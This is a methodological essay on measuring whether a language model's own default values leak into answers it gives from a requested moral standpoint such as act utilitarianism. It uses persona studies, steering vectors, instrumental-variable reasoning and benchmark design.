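# Testing for default-value leakage by shifting a language model's own values

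## Default values, requested moral standpoints and leakage between them

People often ask a large language model to answer a moral question from a particular standpoint. A student might ask what a utilitarian would say about organ donation, and a social scientist might ask for a conservative voter's reply. Both want the answer that follows from the standpoint they named. But training also gives a model values of its own, which may affect its answers from any standpoint. One way to test for this is to change those values, ask the same question from the same standpoint again, and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have published work on parts of this test, though often for other purposes and under other names, so a few terms need defining first.

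A model's *default values* are the value priorities its answers show when the user requests no standpoint. "The model's own values" means the same thing, and neither phrase implies anything about an inner life. The *requested standpoint* is the moral theory or outlook the user asks the model to answer from. *Default-value leakage* is the influence of the default values on an answer that should follow from the requested standpoint.

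Default values differ between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios and had them label their own reasoning with one of six options. Across all five, at least 75% of the labels were either utilitarian or deontological (a deontologist judges an act by duties and rules, and not only by its results). Gemini 3 Flash chose the utilitarian label more than the other models did, about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose the deontological one 41 to 45% of the time. These labels are self-descriptions and may not describe what produced the verdicts. They also don't show how well the same models could apply a theory on request, which is a separate ability. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) made the same distinction, and kept the names of theories out of its prompts to avoid measuring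 how well a model follows instructions.

### A model answering as an act utilitarian

Suppose the user asks the model to answer as an act utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry describes the core of this view as the claim that an act is right if and only if the total good it brings about for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act open to the agent at the time. Utilitarians add that the good is welfare and that everyone's welfare counts equally.

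Some questions have a single answer on this view. In a case that philosophers call Transplant, five hospital patients will each die without a new organ, and a sixth person, in for routine tests, has tissue that matches all five. A surgeon could kill the sixth and save the others. The case also has to stipulate that the five will recover fully, that nobody will ever find out, and that the surgeon knows all this with high probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with these details, classical utilitarianism implies that operating is right and refusing to operate is wrong. Most people find this abominable, which is why critics of the theory use the example. This is a *settled question*, meaning that the requested standpoint, as specified, gives one answer. Some utilitarians avoid the conclusion by holding that a killing is a worse outcome than a death, so a user who wants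 their version has to specify it.

Other questions stay open. For example, a widow asks an old friend whether her late husband was faithful. He was not, and only the friend knows. The truth would make her miserable for years, while a lie would leave her content and nobody would ever discover it. Yet she wants a true picture of her marriage more than she wants to be spared the pain. Nobody else has a stake. What should the friend do?

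If welfare means pleasure and the absence of pain, as the classic utilitarians held, the friend should lie. If it means getting what one prefers, as preference utilitarians hold, the friend should tell her the truth. Both groups are act utilitarians, so the instruction "answer as an act utilitarian" does not specify which account of welfare to use. This makes the case an *open question*, meaning that the requested standpoint allows more than one answer. A model that gives a definite reply has made an *interpretive choice* by picking one of several readings or applications that the standpoint allows. Transplant requires no such choice because, assuming that the six people have comparable lives ahead of them, five survivors are better than one on either account of welfare.

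Real instructions leave much of this unspecified. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) uses a system prompt (the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation) that requires decisions that "maximize overall utility and welfare" but does not define welfare. The encyclopedia entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. Theorists can differ, for example, on whether to count actual or foreseeable consequences, and whether to maximise total or average welfare. A government deciding whether to hand out free contraceptives may get opposite advice depending on whether it maximises the total or the average, if a larger and poorer population would have more welfare in total but less per person. A user who names a moral theory in one word has usually decided none of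 this, so the model has to fill in the rest.

### Why the answers alone do not show leakage

The obvious check is to ask the model a question and compare its answer with the theory, and developers do this. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) set up OpenAI's GPT-4o as a utilitarian adviser and as a deontological one, and a validation study reported that both reliably gave answers in line with the intended principles. This check is useful, but it cannot show why the answers agree with the theory.

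The trolley problem shows why leakage is hard to detect when a model's default answer matches the requested standpoint. A runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the case to four OpenAI models without requesting any standpoint, 100 times for each wording. When the prompt described the scenario in full, between 94% and 100% of answers endorsed pulling the lever. If the prompt also told the model to answer as an act utilitarian, it would presumably endorse pulling the lever again, as the theory requires, but a model that ignored the instruction would score just as well.

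The footbridge version, in which saving the five means pushing a man to his death, is more useful. GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer in 0% of cases on all four wordings that Himmelreich tried. If it recommended pushing when asked to answer as a utilitarian, that would at least show that the instruction had an effect. However, a model's default can vary with the wording of the prompt. In the trolley case, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever 99% of the time when asked whether it was morally permissible, but 14% of the time when the prompt merely named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", largely because it refused or hedged.

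Matching answers are harder still to interpret on open questions. Imagine a model whose default values put honesty first. With no standpoint requested, it advises the friend to tell the widow the truth, and it gives the same advice as an act utilitarian. Perhaps the user had specified preference utilitarianism, in which case the theory simply agrees with the default and there is nothing to explain. If the user left welfare undefined, the model may have adopted the preference reading for reasons unconnected with honesty, say because that reading is common in the economics it was trained on. Or the leaning towards honesty produced the answer, by tipping the choice of reading or by inflating the guess at how badly a lie would turn out. The last route is a live possibility, since *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values bias even their numerical estimates. The wording of the advice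 could be identical in every one of these cases. (Whether a user has any ground for complaint when default values settle a point that the theory leaves open is a further question.)

A model's stated reasons are only limited evidence of leakage. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared ten ethical instructions on moral dilemmas and checked whether each answer fitted its explanation. Under the deontological instruction, the two conflicted in 14% of cases. The explanations often included a rule against ever harming innocents, but the model still decided by consequences when the stakes were high. This pattern suggests leakage, but a model that could recite the rules and had trouble applying them would also produce it.

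### Two studies that varied the persona

Most of the evidence on how far default values persist comes from studies of personas, the characters or roles that a model adopts. Researchers keep the model fixed, change the persona in the prompt, and see how much the answers change.

An early role-play-at-scale study, *When Prompting Fails to Sway* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024), tested seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered two standard psychological questionnaires as 200 different personas, which a program assembled at random from attributes such as age, sex, income, occupation, religion and country. One questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the other asked about personal values such as security and independence. Each question had six possible answers, but on average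 about 60% of the replies to a question were the same, and on some questions more than 95% were. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o strongly agreed in over 90% of their replies that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do, while views on authority varied more.

Lee and colleagues then drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that each model's responses correlated across the sets at around 0.99, which they took as a sign of deep-rooted bias. The correlation mainly shows that 200 personas are enough to get a stable average. Two random samples of 200 real people from one population would also give very similar averages on each question, however much the individuals disagreed. The concentration of responses on one option is stronger evidence of bias, but the analysis did not compare it with the answers of real people with the same attributes, and many real people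 are against hurting animals.

The personas are also a poor stand-in for a moral standpoint. One was a divorced Black Muslim farm owner of 33, born in Macao and living in Italy, with a top income and no schooling beyond early childhood. Nobody could infer from this what he thinks about fairness in law, and nearly every question put to him is open in the sense above. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that differences in moral judgement between personas came mainly from ideology and personality, while age and country had little effect.

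Later results are mixed. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the same moral questionnaire to 15 models in 100 written personas, and the personas clearly changed the scores. On a scale from 0 to 5, the personas' mean ratings on a question typically had a standard deviation of about 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. But Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and found that a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to 131 ethical scenarios. They had human data for personality but none for those scenarios, so it is hard to say how much ideology should have explained.

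A simulation of the European Parliament can be checked against a record of how the real members voted, which the questionnaires lack. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four models from the Llama and Qwen families play 710 members of the parliament in 47 votes from 2024. The prompt included details such as the member's name, country, national party and European group, and anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793 (a measure of accuracy across the three possible votes, where 1 is perfect). Since about 77% of the real votes were in favour, a program that always voted in favour would have scored 0.666.

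The researchers also asked the models to vote without a persona. Two of the four, the larger Llama and the larger Qwen, backed 43 of the 47 proposals, which put their voting records closest to those of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and the liberal Renew group. When given personas, the models predicted the votes of centre-left and progressive members best and those of groups at the edges worst, on the far left as well as the right. In a follow-up, the researchers replaced the speeches with artificial ones that took the opposite side. The larger Llama then changed its votes far more when playing members at the edges than when playing centrists. Kreutner and colleagues interpret this as a centre-left bias that persists under the persona, with the model failing to maintain views far from its own.

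They may be right, but the results could also reflect a general tendency to vote in favour. The models tended to do so anyway, and about two thirds of the original speeches favoured the proposal. The centre groups pass most legislation, so this tendency and a centre-left outlook predict nearly the same votes. The tendency would also account for the poor results at both ends of the political spectrum, which a left-leaning bias explains less well. With the opposite speeches and no persona, the larger Llama backed 32 proposals, down from 43 with the original speeches, so at least part of its "default politics" came from the debate in the prompt. The researchers warn that the artificial speeches may have differed from the real ones in length and style.

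When a model's answers under a persona stay close to its default, the persona may really call for those answers, the model may have too little information about the person to answer differently, or the default values may be leaking in. Leakage means that the answers would have been different if the default values had been different. Both studies kept each model's default values constant, so more or better personas would not settle which explanation is right.

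### Three ways to change the default values

Changing a model's default values means working on the model as well as the prompt. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and each of its layers calculates new lists from the previous ones. These lists are the model's *activations*. They change with every prompt, whereas the *weights*, the numbers that govern the calculation, are set by training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a simple linear method could read moral foundations from the activations, particularly in the middle layers. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, alters the weights and so affects every later conversation.

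A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when researchers stop adding the vector. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) built such vectors for act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology in three small open models. *Targeted fine-tuning* is training meant to change one value and little else. The remaining method is to compare models whose default values already differ, such as the Gemini and GPT models that Madur tested. This requires no access to the models' internals, but the models also differ in size, training data and much else, and any of these differences could change the answer.

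## Stating what a shift in the model's values would show

Saying that a model's default values leak into its answer is a claim about cause and effect. Let V stand for the default values, F for the requested standpoint, Q for the question and A for the answer. In the widow case, F is act utilitarianism with no account of welfare specified, and Q is whether the friend should tell her the truth. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so A has to summarise many replies, for instance as the share that advise telling her. Default values leak if changing V would change A while F and Q stay the same.

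The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry defines a causal effect in nearly the same way, as the difference between the value an outcome would take if an intervention set the cause to one level and the value it would take at another level, with the background held fixed. Here the background is F, Q and everything else that affects the reply, including the wording of the prompt. The size of the effect can depend on that background. For example, making a model more honest might change its advice about the widow but not its verdict on Transplant. A model's amount of leakage is therefore defined only for a given standpoint and question.

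Changing the stakes in the prompt, for example by putting fifty people on the tram track instead of five or having the widow suffer for weeks rather than years, alters Q but not V. If the answers change, the model responds to consequences, as an act utilitarian should. But a model that ignored the instruction and weighed consequences by default would also change its answers.

### The leakage ratio

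Whether a change in A is large depends on how far the values moved. One yardstick is how much the same shift changes the answer when the user requests no standpoint. Dividing one change by the other gives the *leakage ratio*, which is a proposed measure and not an established one:

leakage ratio = [A(F, shifted) − A(F, unshifted)] ÷ [A(no standpoint, shifted) − A(no standpoint, unshifted)]

Suppose the shift gives honesty more weight, so that by default the model more often advises the friend to tell the truth. A ratio near 0 means its advice as an act utilitarian has hardly changed. A ratio near 1 means this advice changed as much as the default advice did, so requesting a standpoint did not shield the answer from the shift. The model may still have followed the instruction, since the two sets of answers can start far apart and move by the same amount in the same direction. A ratio below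 0 means the answers moved in opposite directions. This could happen if the model treats the instruction as a request to depart from its own view, so that as it gives honesty more weight, it portrays utilitarians as more willing to lie.

The ratio is useless when the denominator is small, because a few stray replies can then turn a value near 0 into 5 or −5. The denominator can be small because the shift was weak or because the model's default answers were already near one extreme. For example, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever almost every time by default on one wording of the trolley problem, so even a successful shift towards utilitarian values could hardly change its answers there.

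Subtracting one effect from the other, instead of dividing, gives a measure that stays finite when both effects are small. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) steers models towards and away from treating a sentence as ambiguous, and defines "selectivity" as the mean effect on ambiguous sentences minus the mean effect on clear ones. However, such a difference tends to grow with the strength of the shift, which makes studies hard to compare. It seems best to report the numerator and denominator alongside any ratio.

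### The ratio as an instrumental-variable estimate

Statisticians call a ratio of this form a *Wald estimate*. They use it when they cannot set a cause directly but have an *instrument*, something that pushes the cause up or down. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a randomised trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. The assignment is the instrument, taking the treatment is the cause, and the patient's health is the outcome. To estimate the treatment's effect on the patients whose behaviour the assignment changed, statisticians divide the assignment's effect on health by its effect on treatment-taking.

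In a leakage test, the value shift is the instrument, V is the cause, and the answer under the requested standpoint is the outcome. Nobody can observe V directly, so the change in the default answer has to serve as a proxy for the change in V.

Walker and colleagues list three assumptions. The instrument must be associated with the cause (relevance), it must share no uncontrolled causes with the outcome (independence), and it must affect the outcome only through the cause (the exclusion restriction). A manipulation check can establish relevance, but the exclusion restriction is much harder to establish. If D is the change in the default answer, L is the true leakage, and B is whatever the shift adds to the answer under the standpoint by some other route, then the ratio equals (L × D + B) ÷ D, which is L + B/D. If B is not zero, the ratio is therefore wrong by B/D, even when there is no leakage,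 and the same B produces a larger error when the shift is weaker.

Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, re-ran 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 articles. In 68 of them, the estimate was larger than the one from ordinary regression, and in 24 it was at least five times larger. Among studies with non-experimental instruments, the gap was widest where the instrument was weakest. The researchers attribute this mainly to failures of independence or exclusion combined with small denominators. The pattern almost vanished among experiments. A value shift is an experiment, since the researcher decides when to apply it. This helps with independence, but a steering vector could still affect the answer by another route.

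A weak shift also makes the ratio erratic, even when all three assumptions hold. In one scenario simulated in *Transformation to estimate the causal effect in Mendelian randomization study*, the middle half of the estimation errors ran from −2.92 to 3.09 with the weakest instrument and from −0.51 to 0.48 with the strongest. A common rule is that the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument moved the cause, should be above 10. With a single instrument, this means a change of more than about three standard errors. Londschien (2025) writes in *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* that an expected F above 10 ensures, in large samples, that nominal 95% confidence intervals contain the true value at least 85% of the time. But the rule is easy to pass by mistake. Lal and colleagues found that researchers often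 overstated the strength of their instruments by treating related observations as independent. Someone who collects 100 replies to each of ten dilemmas and wants to generalise to other dilemmas has closer to ten observations than a thousand.

A leakage ratio pooled across dilemmas mostly describes the questions whose default answers moved, and it gives little information about questions whose default answers stayed the same. This follows by analogy from Imbens and Angrist (1994), who showed that, under mild conditions, an instrument identifies the average effect for the units whose treatment it influences. Pooling also requires the shift to move default answers in one direction. If a shift towards honesty makes some default answers more honest and others less so, the changes cancel and the denominator shrinks.

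Even if the exclusion restriction fails, the numerator still measures the total causal effect of the instrument on the outcome, as *Identifying culture as cause* explains for instruments generally. A developer who only wants to know whether a planned round of fine-tuning will change a utilitarian adviser's answers can therefore ignore the ratio. Someone who wants to attribute the change to the model's default values also needs to know whether the fine-tuning changed the answers through those values.

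### Woodward's conditions for an intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions a manipulation must meet to show that one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four, most of which are hard for a value shift to meet.

The shift must be the only cause of V, cutting V off from everything that previously determined it. Steering doesn't do this, because training and the prompt still influence V. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call interventions that leave earlier causes in place "soft" and those that remove them "hard". Ablation comes closer to being hard, because it sets the activations' component along a chosen direction to a fixed value, whatever the prompt. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models settle on the language of a reply, tests ablation as well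 as steering. Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that soft interventions, which econometricians call instruments, can still give reliable information about causes, so this condition is the least worrying of the four.

The shift must not affect A except through V, which is the exclusion restriction again. In the encyclopedia's example of a violation, a drug does nothing, but the experimenter's act of giving it has a placebo effect, so patients who take it recover more often.

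Whatever causes the shift must not also affect A by another route. A researcher who builds an honesty vector from stories about unfaithful husbands and then tests it on the widow would break this rule, because the stories influence both the vector and the choice of question. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar worry about steering vectors built from pairs of prompts, such as one containing "love" and one containing "hate". The text the prompts share can affect both the steering prompt and the output. The problem is worse in comparisons between models, because a developer's training choices affect both the model's values and its skill at following instructions.

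Finally, the shift must not change any other cause of A, except those through which V acts. This condition can fail for ordinary reasons. For example, the provider might update the model between the two runs, or the researcher might give the fine-tuned copy a different system prompt.

According to the encyclopedia, checking these conditions need not be circular, because the causal knowledge required need not include the relationship under test. For example, a researcher can measure whether a shift has damaged a model's grasp of utilitarianism without knowing whether its values leak. Some causal knowledge is still necessary. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) points out that asking whether an action is an intervention on X already assumes a causal model, because one has to know whether the action affected everything else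 only through X.

### Changing several things at once

Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* if it affects the outcome through something besides its target. In a case Dong takes from Hernán and Taubman, one trial reduces obesity through exercise and another through diet. Deaths fall further in the exercise trial because exercise also improves health in ways that don't depend on weight. Dong argues that obesity may still have a definite effect on mortality, and that researchers could recover it by subtracting this extra benefit, if they can estimate its size from other data, or by measuring and adjusting for a variable through which the benefit occurs.

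A shift towards honesty would be fat-handed if it also made the model blunter or more likely to refuse. In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that no conceptual tools exist for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions. Dong also doubts that an intervention that breaks two of Woodward's conditions will be of much use. Steering risks being both fat-handed and soft. Its softness is tolerable if the researcher can rule out or measure the other ways steering could affect the result.

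An *ambiguous manipulation* has a different fault, which lies in the target itself. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who try to find out how total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it, but the researchers don't know this. Setting total cholesterol to medium through high HDL and low LDL gives a 10% chance of heart disease, while setting it to medium through low HDL and high LDL gives an 80% chance. A randomised trial would produce a single number that depended on which diet or drug the researchers used, and they couldn't detect the problem from the results.

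"Honesty" could be a total of this kind, combining an aversion to stating falsehoods with a readiness to volunteer painful truths. Two shifts could raise a model's score on an honesty questionnaire by the same amount, one by strengthening the aversion and the other by strengthening the readiness. After the first shift, the friend might change the subject when the widow asks, while after the second he might tell her everything. The two experiments could then give different leakage ratios for "honesty" even if both were run correctly.

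The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines' cholesterol example, either way of reaching medium cholesterol leads to a 30% chance of heart disease, so the components no longer matter for that outcome, though they still matter for another disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, the parts of honesty might be interchangeable in one dilemma but not in another. A researcher can find out by shifting the parts separately. If that is impossible, the most informative answer, according to Spirtes and Scheines, is the whole range of possible effects. For a leakage test, this means shifting the value in several ways and reporting the range of results.

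### Rival paths from the shift to the answer

A shift could change A without any leakage through at least four routes, and they distort the ratio differently.

Training that shifts the model's values might also change how the model understands the theory. For example, a model trained on honest conversations might describe act utilitarianism as forbidding lies. This would affect only the numerator, since the default prompt names no theory, and it could raise or lower the ratio. If the new values themselves lead the model to misread the theory, that is leakage by definition, but a comprehension check can detect only that the understanding changed, not what changed it.

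The shift might also change how closely the model follows instructions. If the original model faithfully answers as a utilitarian would, but the shifted copy ignores the request and gives its own view, the answers will move towards the new default. This would look like leakage in the original model even though it had none. A shift that made the model more obedient could instead hide leakage that the original model had.

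A third possibility is that steering damages the model generally. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) reports that helpfulness falls quadratically once steering is strong enough. A badly disrupted model might answer a yes-or-no question more or less at random, pulling both sets of answers towards 50%. If the default advice was mostly to tell the widow the truth, and the advice from a pleasure-based utilitarianism was mostly to lie, the two would move in opposite directions. The ratio would then be negative without any meaningful change in the model's values.

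The last path is direct overwriting, in which the shift adds words to the answer without acting through anything like a value. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) finds that, as steering grows stronger, a model's output tends to converge on the words that the steered component promotes. A vector that simply made "tell her" more likely would raise both sets of answers by a similar amount, so the ratio would be close to 1, as it would with complete leakage.

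If researchers can measure an intermediate step, they can sometimes estimate how much of an effect passes through it and how much takes another path. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this for steering that changes how often a model declines to answer, separating changes in the model's confidence from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. A leakage test could use scores for comprehension and obedience in a similar way, though the split would be only as accurate as the scores.

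### Placebo shifts and null results

A placebo shift is a change of similar size and kind that should not affect the target value. If it alters the utilitarian answers as much as the honesty shift does, the effect is not specific to honesty.

For steering, the usual control is a random direction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the risk that adding any large vector can push activations outside the range that real text produces. This alone might change the output, so *Steering the Language Axis* compares its steering with random vectors of the same length. Its activations have 2,048 dimensions, and in a space that large a random vector is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of interest. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a clean result. Steering along a direction learned from 200 questions changed the results on 617 others by 9.1 percentage points between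 the two extreme settings, while neither a random direction nor one perpendicular to the learned direction had a statistically significant effect.

A random direction mainly controls for general damage. It has no particular tendency to make a model disobedient or more likely to say "tell her", so passing this test does not rule out the other three paths. A harder test would use a vector built by the same method for an unrelated trait, such as a preference for formal prose. For fine-tuning, the equivalent would be training on the same number of examples, in the same format, that have no bearing on honesty.

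If the value shift also has no effect, either the values don't leak or the shift was too weak. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result. A readout from a model's activations predicted fairly well how settled it was on its next action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on new data. Yet steering towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. No direction already known to work was available for that model, so the failure might be due to the layers and directions tested.

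In a leakage test, a numerator near zero is therefore evidence against leakage only if the denominator is clearly not zero. That may not be enough, because a shift that changes V when the prompt contains a bare question might change it less when the prompt also contains a long instruction about utilitarianism. One possible control is an instruction of the same length to answer from the model's own considered view. The leakage ratio for that instruction should be close to 1. If it is close to 0, the shift stops working whenever the prompt contains an instruction, and a low ratio under act utilitarianism is no evidence that the standpoint kept the default values out.

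## Choosing the questions and measuring the default values

A leakage test compares a model's answers before and after a value shift. The researcher therefore needs to establish, preferably before running any model, which answers the requested standpoint permits and how to tell whether the default values moved. The procedure below is a proposal, although several of its steps come from published benchmarks.

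### Writing out the standpoint

The widow case showed that "answer as an act utilitarian" does not say what welfare is. A fuller instruction might read:

> Answer as a hedonistic act utilitarian. An act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would foreseeably produce a greater total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally. Nothing else matters in itself.

This specifies which account of welfare to use, that foreseeable consequences count, and that total welfare matters rather than the average. The question has to be equally specific about the facts. If the widow case didn't say that nobody would ever discover the lie, a model could justify either answer by guessing the odds of discovery, and its default values might affect the guess.

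The short instruction is also worth keeping, because few users write instructions this long. It leaves the widow question open, while the long one settles it one way and a version with preferences in place of pleasure settles it the other way. One story therefore provides three test questions that differ by only a few words.

### Sorting and marking the questions

The next step is to sort the questions into settled, open and value-irrelevant ones. A question is value-irrelevant if giving the target value more or less weight should make no difference to the answer. When the target is honesty, the trolley problem qualifies because it involves no communication. Transplant may not qualify, because the surgeon has to hide what he did, and the weight a model gives honesty might affect its answer. Value-irrelevant questions should also have one correct answer under the standpoint. If an honesty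 shift changes the answers to these questions, it has had a side effect.

The settled questions that involve honesty should include some where the standpoint requires a lie and some where it requires the truth. Where it requires the truth, the model's answers may already be near the ceiling, so those questions are mainly useful for testing shifts away from honesty.

People who know the theory should then record whether the written standpoint requires, permits or excludes each possible answer, and why. Three philosophers who have taught the theory would be a reasonable minimum. They work separately and see the standpoint and the questions but no model's answers, because a fluent answer might persuade them that the theory allows it. They should finish before the researcher has the results, since a researcher who already had them could reclassify a question as open if its result was awkward.

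If two markers disagree because they assumed different accounts of welfare, the written standpoint has a gap, and the researcher should fill it and ask for new marks. If one marker made a mistake, discussion will usually reveal it. If the markers still disagree after that, the researcher should treat the question as open and permit every answer that a marker still defends. The researcher should also report how often the markers agreed before discussion, since it would be odd to expect a model to apply the theory more consistently than they do.

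*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) includes a blind check of this kind. The benchmark has 345 high-stakes dilemmas, each with several descriptions of a "Character A" who favours one side, is torn between the two, or sees the force of both but puts one first. Respondents judge whether the character would find an action acceptable, answering yes, no or ambiguous. Three students who did not know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly, with an average kappa of 0.985 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). However, GPT-4o had drafted each description to fit an intended answer, and five inspectors had then refined it. Working out what a moral theory implies is harder, so philosophers will probably agree less.

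*MoReBench* (2025) is the closest thing to a ready-made set of questions about named theories. Its marking criteria for moral dilemmas were written by 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates. MoReBench-Theory, a subset, has 30 scenarios for each of five theories: Bentham's act utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, Aristotelian virtue ethics, and the social-contract theories of T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier. The experts worked from detailed definitions and were instructed to reason only within the given theory.

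The criteria grade the reasoning and not the verdict. The developers checked this using strong arguments that experts wrote for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas from the main benchmark, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55). Ignoring the verdict is sensible for general moral advice, but a leakage test depends on knowing which conclusions a theory permits, so the scenarios are usable only after philosophers have marked the permitted answers. The criteria may be more useful for checking comprehension, but a researcher should remove any that conflict with the theory being tested. For example, some criteria penalise illegal or harmful advice, and the act-utilitarian answer to Transplant is both.

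Finally, the researcher has to decide how to score the answers, including how many times to ask each question and what to do with refusals. On open questions, the researcher also has to decide whether to offer the option "the standpoint allows either", which is difficult because models often fail to choose such an option when they should. In *CLASH*, GPT-5 answered correctly about 95% of the time when the character had mixed feelings but a clear priority, but only 24% of the time when the character was evenly torn. The best model on the evenly torn cases, a large Mistral model, reached 63%. One solution is to ask first whether the standpoint settles the matter, and then which answer the model would give if it had to choose.

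### Wording the request

There are two obvious ways to ask a model to answer from a given standpoint. One is to assign it a role, as in "You are a person who holds X", which leaves the model to fill in what else such a person would think. The other is to request an inference, as in "Which answer follows from X, whatever your own opinion?" Two studies compared similar wordings, but neither tested this exact pair.

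Lee, Kwon and colleagues normally asked about the character in the third person. When they switched to first-person wording, accuracy fell significantly (p < 0.001). Some pairs of values were exceptions. For example, first-person wording worked better for steering models towards safety when safety conflicted with self-esteem. The researchers suggest that this is because training emphasises safety, so the model's own preference matched the role. If so, first-person wording gives the default values more influence over the answers, which raises accuracy when they match the role and lowers it when they don't.

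They also measured how far a character description could move a model from one value towards another, as a share of the largest possible shift. Models with a strong default preference for one value were harder to move towards the other (r = −0.243). The correlation was much stronger for the Qwen and Llama models (−0.629 and −0.547) and not significant for the Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 models. Leakage would produce this pattern, but they did not change the models' own values. The default preference is also part of the formula for steerability, so the formula itself could produce some of the correlation.

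The second study, *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models endorse or reject a moral outlook and then respond to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. The test places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The table gives the results for utilitarianism. The shift is the average distance between a model's positions when endorsing utilitarianism and when rejecting it. The last column shows how similar the models' directions of movement were, from 0 (scattered) to 1 (identical).

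| Wording | Average shift | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a person who strongly endorses/rejects" utilitarianism | 3.31 | 0.22 |
| Your own moral outlook is shown by these questionnaire answers | 3.67 | 0.75 |
| Another person gave these questionnaire answers; predict that person's views | 5.37 | 0.70 |
| A voter gave these questionnaire answers; choose the position that would appeal most | 6.08 | 0.93 |

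Models agreed least when given the short description, which suggests that they interpreted "utilitarianism" differently. This is another reason to write the standpoint out. Moving from the first to the third person increased the shift by nearly half, and Yuan and colleagues think the third-person wording lets models follow the given standpoint more directly.

A larger shift isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers also tested people, and those who leaned utilitarian were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who did not. The models' average shifts on the same two axes were 2.35 and 1.95 with first-person wording, and 2.81 and 2.82 with third-person wording, so the first-person wording came closer to the human difference on both. The comparison is loose, however, because a person counted as utilitarian after approving of most of the utilitarian choices,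 while the models had to endorse all of them.

The models' stated reasons also give some support to third-person wording. GPT-4o rated how well each reason was based on the given outlook, on a scale from 1 to 5. For utilitarianism, the average rating was 3.3 with first-person wording and 4.3 with third-person wording. Third-person wording also scored higher for four of the other six outlooks, the exceptions being deontology and fairness.

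On balance, "which answer follows from X" seems the better wording for someone who wants a correct answer. A leakage test should use both wordings, because people use both and it would be useful to know whether one leaks less. It may also be worth dropping "whatever your own opinion" in some runs, because those words draw attention to the model's own view and might lead it to exaggerate the difference between that view and the theory.

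### Questionnaires, dilemmas and free text

Researchers usually measure default values with questionnaires designed for people. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people in a sentence or two each, and respondents rate how similar they are to each person. The answers give scores for ten values, such as benevolence, tradition, security and power. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which supplied the statement about hurting a defenceless animal, has six questions on each of its five moral concerns.

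Neither questionnaire gives a separate score for honesty, so a researcher who wants to shift honesty has to write new items. One in the style of the Portrait Values Questionnaire might be: "She tells people the truth about themselves even when it hurts. How much like you is this person?" Other items should cover the aversion to stating falsehoods, which is the other part of honesty. The standard questionnaires are still useful for checking that other values did not change.

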